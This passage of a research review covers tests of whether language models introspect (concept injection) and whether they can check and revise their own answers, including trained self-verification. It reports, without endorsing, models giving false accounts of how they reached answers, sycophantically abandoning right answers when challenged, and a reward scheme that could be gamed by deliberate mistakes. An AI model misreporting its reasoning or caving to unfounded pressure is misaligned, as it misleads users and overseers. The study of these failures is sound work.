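A general increase in the model's willingness to say yes would not explain these figures, although the document may have caused one, since it also included the summary of Lindsey's study. Without an injection, the document raised "yes" answers from 0.2% to 0.8%, which multiplies the odds by about four. The same increase in odds would raise the 0.3% with an injection to only about 1.2%. Something about the injection must have affected the answer much more strongly when the document was present.

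Even without the document, the network contained a signal of the injection. When the researchers translated each layer's activations into words, "yes" became highly probable near layer 60 of 64, then faded in the last few layers. Training may teach assistants to deny having such states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the internal directions associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. At those rates, about 90% of the model's "yes" answers would still be right if half the trials contained an injection.

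The document helped Qwen, but perhaps not because of the information in it. A false description, which said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, worked about as well as the true one. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed especially prominent, meaningless filler text gave the best results. The true description lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, where 50% is chance.

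Injection also affected some answers that had nothing to do with introspection. Answers to clear factual questions barely changed, but on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, it moved more on these questions than on the questions about injection. So part of the effect may be that injection shifts any answer the model is unsure of.

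However, Qwen could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the prompt that worked best for this task, it nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Random disturbance could not produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the model knew it was reporting on itself.

### Introspection or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the text the model received. It must also require second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, such as "my normal state has changed". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a limit could detect injections reliably without doing anything like introspection.

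Some earlier evidence fails the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's activations, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues matched its accuracy with a simple classifier given only the words of each sentence. When they made the grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always predicting the more common group.

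Concept injection meets the first condition because it gives the model something to report that isn't in the text. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are always true together. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

The researchers used open models because they did not have access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B passed the original test with few false alarms, but they also reported injected thoughts after the prompt about an obsession. This result alone is weak evidence, because the only other option was to report that nothing had happened, and a prompt like that arguably does plant a thought. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama did about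 as well as chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

So these models' reports probably reflect a sensitivity to anything unusual. This doesn't rule out self-monitoring, as Singh and colleagues accept, since a system could notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from, as people often do when a song is stuck in their heads.

A detector of oddness would not by itself explain how Claude names the right concept, but naming might not require introspection either. The oddness could trigger the "yes", and the injected vector could then make "dust" the most probable word to finish the sentence. If so, a model's ability to detect an injection might vary independently of its ability to identify the concept. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, prompts that improved one tended to improve the other, which suggests a shared ability, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues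 found no significant link in two larger models.

Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to have an internal representation of the state it reports, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of one. Both sides agree that some reports depend on internal states, and they disagree mainly about whether this counts as introspective awareness.

### The dispute in December 2026

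Tests on additional open models have mostly favored the skeptics. *Introspection or entropy?* tested whether injection makes models answer "yes" more often only to questions about injected thoughts or also to unrelated factual questions, and concluded that current open models do not introspect. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

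Shiller also says that we can't draw definitive conclusions, because outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading companies' own models, which are the most plausible candidates. It would be a mistake to assume either that Claude works like Llama or that it has an ability Llama lacks. Shiller puts the burden on researchers at the companies to show that their models are different, which seems fair, since they can run the missing controls. Giving Claude the choice between an altered prompt and altered activations would be a good start.

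Even a clear success would not show what Claude notices in other situations, since concept injection is unlike anything in ordinary use. The definition of introspection is also disputed, even for humans. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists link human introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

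Whoever is right, reporting that "dust" is unusually active is much simpler than reporting how the network reached an answer or whether it checked it. Networks carry signals about their own errors, but a model that writes "I checked this" may be drawing on such a signal or only writing what people usually write at that point. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95 but gave a false account of how it did so, which shows that an answer can be true even when the account of the process is false. A plausible account doesn't prove that the model checked its answer, since models wrote plausible arguments for answers they had taken from a hint.

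## Asking a model to review and revise its answer, 2023 to 2026

A model that can't reliably describe how it reached an answer might still improve the answer when asked to check it. Soon after ChatGPT came out, a reader named Erwin Mayer proposed having it check its own claims one at a time by suggesting sources, reading what a search returned and rewriting anything the sources didn't support. In Salon's *AI chatbots learned to write before they could learn to think* (2023), Jeffrey Funk and the economist Gary Smith replied that a model able to check facts wouldn't state falsehoods in the first place. They had asked GPT-3 for references on the health benefits of eating a pound of M&Ms a day. As far as they could tell, it made them all up, and it answered yes when they asked if the references were real.

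Funk and Smith's reply assumes that a model uses everything it knows whenever it writes. People don't, which is why proofreading works. They also called internet access a dead end, because models have already trained on the internet. But a model that doesn't remember a page from its training may still be able to use it when it appears in the prompt.

### False claims that a model can recognize

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models state things that they can recognize as false. They gave 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third were about whether a number is prime, a third about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. Over 95% of the replies began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right 40% of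 the time and GPT-4 17%.

The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The researchers call this snowballing, because one early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

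The model produces the first word of its reply in a single pass through the network, but questions such as whether a number is prime take several steps to work out. Once the model has written "No", a made-up factorization is a likely continuation, since people who say that a number isn't prime usually go on to give its factors. Checking one factor is much easier than deciding whether a number is prime.

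The test has two weaknesses. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every question about senators and flights was "no", so a model that tended to give the same answer could score very low. The claims that the models had to judge separately were all false, so the test doesn't show how often they would reject true ones. A tendency to say "no" could explain both why the models got the prime numbers wrong and why they later recognized the mistake. It can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the original mistake was to say "yes".

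When prompted with "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on questions about senators, and their error rates were at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. Today's reasoning models should therefore rarely go wrong by committing to an answer in their first word. But a mistake in the reasoning steps can still lead to others. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made at least one claim that it could recognize as false.

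A model can therefore state a falsehood it can detect, so the argument in Salon fails. But Zhang and colleagues knew which claims to ask about, while a model reviewing its own work has to find the doubtful claims itself.

### Where information about the error comes from

Three methods from 2023 became standard examples of self-correction, although they get their information about errors from different places.

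*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has the same model write a draft, write feedback on it, and use the feedback to write a new version, repeating this up to four times. The prompts include examples of useful feedback. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model wrote that the loop was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, then rewrote the program to use the formula.

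In Self-Refine, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised conversational replies to its first ones by 74.6% to 25.4%, but revision raised its accuracy on school math problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the math problems, although about 25% of its solutions were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Math accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. Self-Refine's large gains came mostly on tasks such as making a reply more engaging. The first version of such a reply may contain no false statements, so these gains are weak evidence that a model can check for truth.

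Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let a model attempt a task several times. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. What tells it that it has failed depends on the task:

- For questions that require combining several facts, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one.
- In a simulated household, a hand-written rule detects failure, for example when the model keeps repeating an action that gets the same response.
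- For programming, the model writes its own tests and a computer runs them.

The programming setup is a mixture, because the computer reliably reports what the program does but the model decides what it should do. On the 50 hardest problems from a set in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved these shares:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

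A difference of 8 points is only four problems, but it has a plausible explanation. Without tests, the model had no way to check whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and sometimes broke it. The benefit also depends on the quality of the tests, which the model writes itself. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems, where about 1% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong. The score fell from 80% to 77% on another set, where 16% of the passing programs were wrong.

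Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, look for errors by asking the same model about the same facts in a different way:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York City that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers each question without seeing the draft. In this case it answers "Chicago".
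4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account and leaves Clinton out.

The researchers mostly used Llama 65B, a base model. Only about 17% of the names it listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The two figures measure different skills, since saying where someone was born is easier than naming people born in a certain place. Still, the model was clearly listing people it could have ruled out.

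Chain-of-Verification raised the share of correct names in a list to as much as 36%, mainly by deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this loss of more than a third of the correct names as relatively small. On factual questions with several answers, the method also found some correct answers that the draft had missed.

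Hiding the draft helped because the model tended to repeat mistakes in its input. Like the consistency checks described earlier, the method can't catch a mistake the model makes both times.

### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the best results depended on access to the correct answers. In Reflexion's question-answering test and in a similar method by Kim and colleagues, a program stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was correct, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

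Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. The last column shows the results for intrinsic self-correction, which is revision without outside information about whether the answer was wrong.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice without help |
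|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The gains with the answer key needn't involve any self-correction. Each commonsense question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

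The losses without the answer key may partly reflect the wording of the request. Kim and colleagues asked the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4 Turbo. After two rounds, its math score fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, a loss of one to three questions out of 200. For the stronger models, the evidence that reviewing didn't help is therefore better than the evidence that it did harm. Llama 2's math score fell much further, from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt.

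Some other apparent successes had simpler explanations. Copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers scored 83.0% on school math with nine responses per question, but a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. Self-Refine had raised the score from 44% to 67% on a task from Madaan and colleagues that required the model to use up to 30 given concepts in a text. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

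### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision could mean that the model didn't notice the error or that it couldn't fix it. To separate these possibilities, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's model PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, each labeled with its first error, if any. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but even with its best prompt it correctly located the error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

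The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first error was. They deleted the chain of thought from that step onward and had the model write a different step and continue. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, this fixed 44% of the wrong answers and broke 7% of the right ones. Restarting from a random step fixed only 20% of the wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding errors. This fits with what Kumaran and colleagues later found, that Gemma approved most of its own wrong answers.

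But restarting before the error is an easy kind of repair. As Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the model needs only the abilities it needed to write the original solution in order to continue from a correct beginning. It doesn't need to understand what went wrong.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' incorrect solutions to math problems and found that the models had trouble locating the error even when given a correct solution.

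Some problems are far easier to check than to solve, which should help a model correct its own answers if it can carry out the check properly. In graph coloring, for example, each point in a network gets a color, and linked points must have different colors. Finding such a coloring can be extremely hard, but a simple program can check one by looking at each link in turn. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) used this problem to test repeated prompting, and Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, studied self-checking on reasoning and planning tasks. According to Samanta and colleagues, their work shows that models without outside feedback struggle to verify their own reasoning and often do worse after revising.

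In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no study had shown successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. They also concluded that revision works with reliable outside feedback, and that large-scale training can enable self-correction. The lists in Chain-of-Verification seem to be one of the exceptions, because each name can be checked separately with an easy question.

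### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps also depends on how accurate the first answers are. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the change:

change = (1 − a)f − ab

This is positive only if

f/b > a/(1 − a)

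For revision to raise accuracy, a model that starts at 50% must fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At 80%, the fix rate must be more than 4 times the break rate, at 95% more than 19 times, and at 99% more than 99 times. For example, a model that is 95% accurate gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. Fixing a fifth of its 50 wrong answers gains 10 right answers, and breaking just over 1% of the right ones loses 10.

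When an answer key limits revision to wrong answers, no right answers are lost. Without a key, revision can lower accuracy if most answers are already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the rates at which revision fixed and broke answers in their object puzzles would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. At those rates, revision helps below an accuracy of about 87% and hurts above it. The calculation assumes that a more accurate model would have the same rates, although it would probably break fewer right answers.

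### Open models in 2026

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this accounting to 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, school math, and problems about whether a causal claim follows from correlations. Asking for a revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The table shows four of them, with ratios calculated from the published counts.

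| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | f/b | f/b needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, math | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, passages | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

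The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy, because it started with far more right answers.

The gain of 25.5 points probably overstates how much reviewing helped Llama 3.1 8B. This model normally solves most such problems when it writes out its working, so a score of 17.4% suggests that the first prompt held it back. The second prompt may simply have given it another chance to reason. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine.

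The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five kinds of instruction for revising their answers to questions about passages, from strongly favoring the first answer to strongly favoring a change. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Pushing models to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A system could also revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained simple classifiers to pick these answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on passages, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. In some cases, the classifier blocked useful revisions. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the classifiers' test questions were always separate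 from the data used to develop them.

Samanta and colleagues had more success getting models to find their own errors. They tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters on math, science and commonsense questions. In their method, the model writes its reasoning in steps, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, and a program restarts the reasoning from just before that step.

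This procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points when the researchers told the models which answers were wrong. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the restarts began before the first error, compared with 17% to 67% when the model had to find the error in ordinary continuous text. Restarting before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it. The researchers had no human answer key for where the errors were, so they used the consensus of three Claude models, which is adequate for comparing the two formats but not for judging the accuracy of either.

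The 2023 finding that models can't locate errors now looks too strong, but models still struggle to judge whether an answer is wrong at all. When the models had to decide this themselves, they flagged about 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. Overall, the procedure corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. At those rates, revision would stop helping once initial accuracy reached about 73%.

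The models also seemed to get worse at recognizing right answers in later rounds. This may be largely a selection effect. An answer leaves the process once the model approves it, so the right answers in the second round include those it failed to recognize in the first.

An improved version of the procedure passes the model's criticisms on to the later steps. Models with at least 14 billion parameters did at least as well with it as with the older methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, which produced almost no gain for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. The difficulty Huang and colleagues reported has therefore persisted in these open models. Neither study covers the leading companies' products.

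### "Are you sure?"

In ordinary use, the request to reconsider usually comes from a person and can sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" often made models change their answers, which often lowered their accuracy.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated this kind of test on newer models, including three from leading companies. They asked 200 difficult math and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!", giving no further information. The table shows the number of right answers, with the numbers of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in brackets.

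| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 fixed, 2 broken) | 166 (11 fixed, 14 broken) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 fixed, 72 broken) | 114 (11 fixed, 30 broken) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 fixed, 9 broken) | 49 (11 fixed, 93 broken) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 fixed, 6 broken) | 77 (18 fixed, 14 broken) |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers after a mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% after a flat contradiction. Some leading models of late 2025 therefore still often abandoned right answers when challenged, though evidently not all did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models, and their successors may behave differently.

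Some deference is reasonable, because people who say "You are wrong!" often have a reason, so the remark is normally some evidence of an error. But a contradiction without an argument is a poor reason to give up an answer that the model can verify by working through the problem again. In this test, the remark was not evidence of an error, because it followed every answer.

Saadat and Nemzer attribute Claude's losses to training that rewards agreement with the user, and the models' stated confidence offers some support for this. In another conversation, they asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100, which they added to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini had the highest total, 13,795, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would score 13,800 if it claimed 100% confidence every time.

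Claude scored 7,876 and GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, whereas reporting 100% confidence in every answer would have given them 6,200 and 6,600. They could beat those totals only by reporting lower confidence, on average, in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The two models that gave up the most right answers under pressure therefore had some information about which answers were right, but apparently made little use of it when a user challenged them.

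## Models trained to check their reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Researchers asked the models in the last section to review their answers but mostly hadn't trained them to do it. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can mark. The reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model learns to check its work only if checking leads to more right answers.

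### Rewarding a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a math problem, read its answer and try again. Before the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there was one.

Two simple kinds of training failed. Training the model on recorded corrections made it better at fixing the recorded mistakes but worse at fixing its own. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right second answers improved both answers, but the second was no better than the first. The model learned to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it, which was enough to earn the full reward.

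Their method, called SCoRe, makes this shortcut less attractive. In the first stage, training rewards the second answer but keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the rewards are:

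| First answer | Second answer | Reward for both answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With these rewards, a model could score higher by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. The model apparently didn't do this, since 60.0% of its first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

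The next table shows the results on 500 competition-style problems. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from the model keeping its right answers. Out of every 100 problems, it changed about 14 fewer right answers to wrong ones than before training, but corrected only about one more wrong answer. It still changed some answers, and these changes now corrected errors more often than they introduced them.

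The benefit over ordinary training was modest. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained to give only one answer got 61.8% right, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers. The gain from reviewing was larger for programming, where a different Gemini model improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second.

One example from the paper reduces to finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave a remainder of 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7. This gave a product of 24 and the correct remainder, 3. The model never mentioned the earlier mistake, so it is unclear whether it found the error or just solved the problem again by an easier method.

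### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simpler method that many developers have since adopted. The researchers started from a base model and trained it on math, programming and logic problems. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but not specifically for checking its work.

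The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all are in the correct format, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the right solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones. If solutions that include a check are right more often, the model will write more checks. But the advantage applies to the whole solution, so a pointless "wait" in a right solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

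During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions became much longer. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In the paper's best-known example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

However, the algebra printed before this remark is correct, and the model then starts again with the same step, squaring both sides. The example shows a model going back over correct work rather than catching an error.

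Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, give a clearer example. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and this week she worked 45 hours. The researchers let Llama 3.3 70B begin a solution, had another model insert an error, and let Llama continue. The chain of thought went like this:

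1. The first 40 hours earn 40 × $10 = $400.
2. Overtime pays 1.5 times the regular rate, which is $15 an hour. (This is the inserted error.)
3. But the problem says 1.2 times, not 1.5, so overtime pays $12 an hour.

The correct total is $400 + 5 × $12 = $460. In the third step, the model compares its working with the problem, finds a difference and changes the result. Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, so it could do this without the kind of training R1-Zero had.

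### Was the checking already there?

Silver and colleagues ran the same test on seven models. The table shows the results for five of them on school math problems.

| Model | Kind | Right without an inserted error | Right after an error in its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Assistant | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Assistant | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Assistant | 96.4% | 43.1% |
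| QwQ 32B Preview | Reasoning | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The larger assistants recovered fairly often, and R1 nearly always did. QwQ's score fell to 24.0% when another model had written the start of the solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training made its checking depend on a familiar style of writing.

Base models sometimes reconsider their answers too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote "wait" and "Aha" in some of its solutions. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave a partly trained base model its own wrong reasoning followed by the word "Wait." The model wrote that its answer was probably wrong, then solved the problem. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that another base model reflected without being prompted to, but far less often than a version trained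 on the output of a reasoning model.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where models' use of the word "wait" comes from. They studied 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that rarely used the word. Accuracy on math problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed very rare in 17 of the 18 cases. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score partly reflects a prompt that didn't suit the base model. Similar phrases, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

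Nearly all the models trained on written reasoning from other models learned to use the word "wait". Olmo 3 began using it late in pretraining, when the data included such reasoning, and reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues also inserted errors into Olmo 3's solutions. After reinforcement learning, words like "wait" were a better sign that an error had just occurred, but the model also used them more often overall.

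Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without making it write out checks of its reasoning, and a model can learn to write "wait" by imitation. Counting words like "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure checking.

### How often a written check changes the answer

A better measure is whether the model changes its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, marked every point where a model reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next one in the same solution.

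Over 90% of the time, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures slightly understate how useful the checks are. A check can't correct an answer that is already right, and most first answers were right on the easier problems. If 80 of 100 first answers are right and checking raises the total to 82, it has fixed at least a tenth of the errors. The method also doesn't count corrections the model makes before its first answer, such as Llama's correction of Eliza's overtime. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, and useful checking should do the opposite.

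Models that write more reflections tend to do better, and Kang and colleagues looked into why. They trained two assistants on solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth. Training on the longest solutions led to scores about 4 points higher than training on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Seeing several routes to the same answer may teach a model to solve problems better, even if it doesn't learn to find mistakes.

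Written corrections also miss any checking that happens silently, such as the recoveries from inserted errors that Phan and colleagues found.

### Training the judge

Rewarding right answers may teach a model to check its work only indirectly, but developers can also reward accurate judgments. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which can't be graded by the final answer alone. Before this training, their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

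The verifier was a language model trained on proofs scored by human experts. It listed the problems in a proof and gave a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The closer its score was to the expert's, the higher its reward. But it could earn a high reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if the errors it listed weren't there.

The researchers therefore trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems on the verifier's list were real and justified the score. Adding its assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so some of this gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

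Finally, they trained a model to write a proof and then assess it. If the output is in the correct format,

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of own score) × (quality of assessment)

The accuracy of the model's own score is 1 minus the distance between that score and the verifier's. The rewards below assume that the meta-verifier gives honest assessments full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
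|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gets more reward for admitting that its proof failed than for falsely claiming that it succeeded, but it gets much more for a correct proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it finishes.

For hard problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and judged each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

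Repeated checks are most useful when their mistakes are independent. If each check had an 80% chance of missing a flaw, 64 independent checks would all miss it less than one time in a million. But repeating a check, like repeating an answer to the same question, doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Does better solving bring better judging?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models in two ways. They rewarded one version for solving math problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each version then judged solutions written by a different model.

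| Size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model correspondingly better at judging solutions. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest gained 4.4 points from learning to solve, nearly as much as from learning to judge. The gap might be limited to very small models, and the experiment didn't test any larger ones.

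Training models to judge answers also made them better at solving problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solved 38.4% of competition and other math problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve them, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. One likely reason is that a good way to judge an answer is to solve the problem and compare, so the models practiced solving while learning to judge. They were also better at recovering from errors the researchers inserted into their reasoning.

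Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the score to 40.3%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also combined them in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* and found that the trained models could improve their results further by checking their own answers.

### The same error in two places

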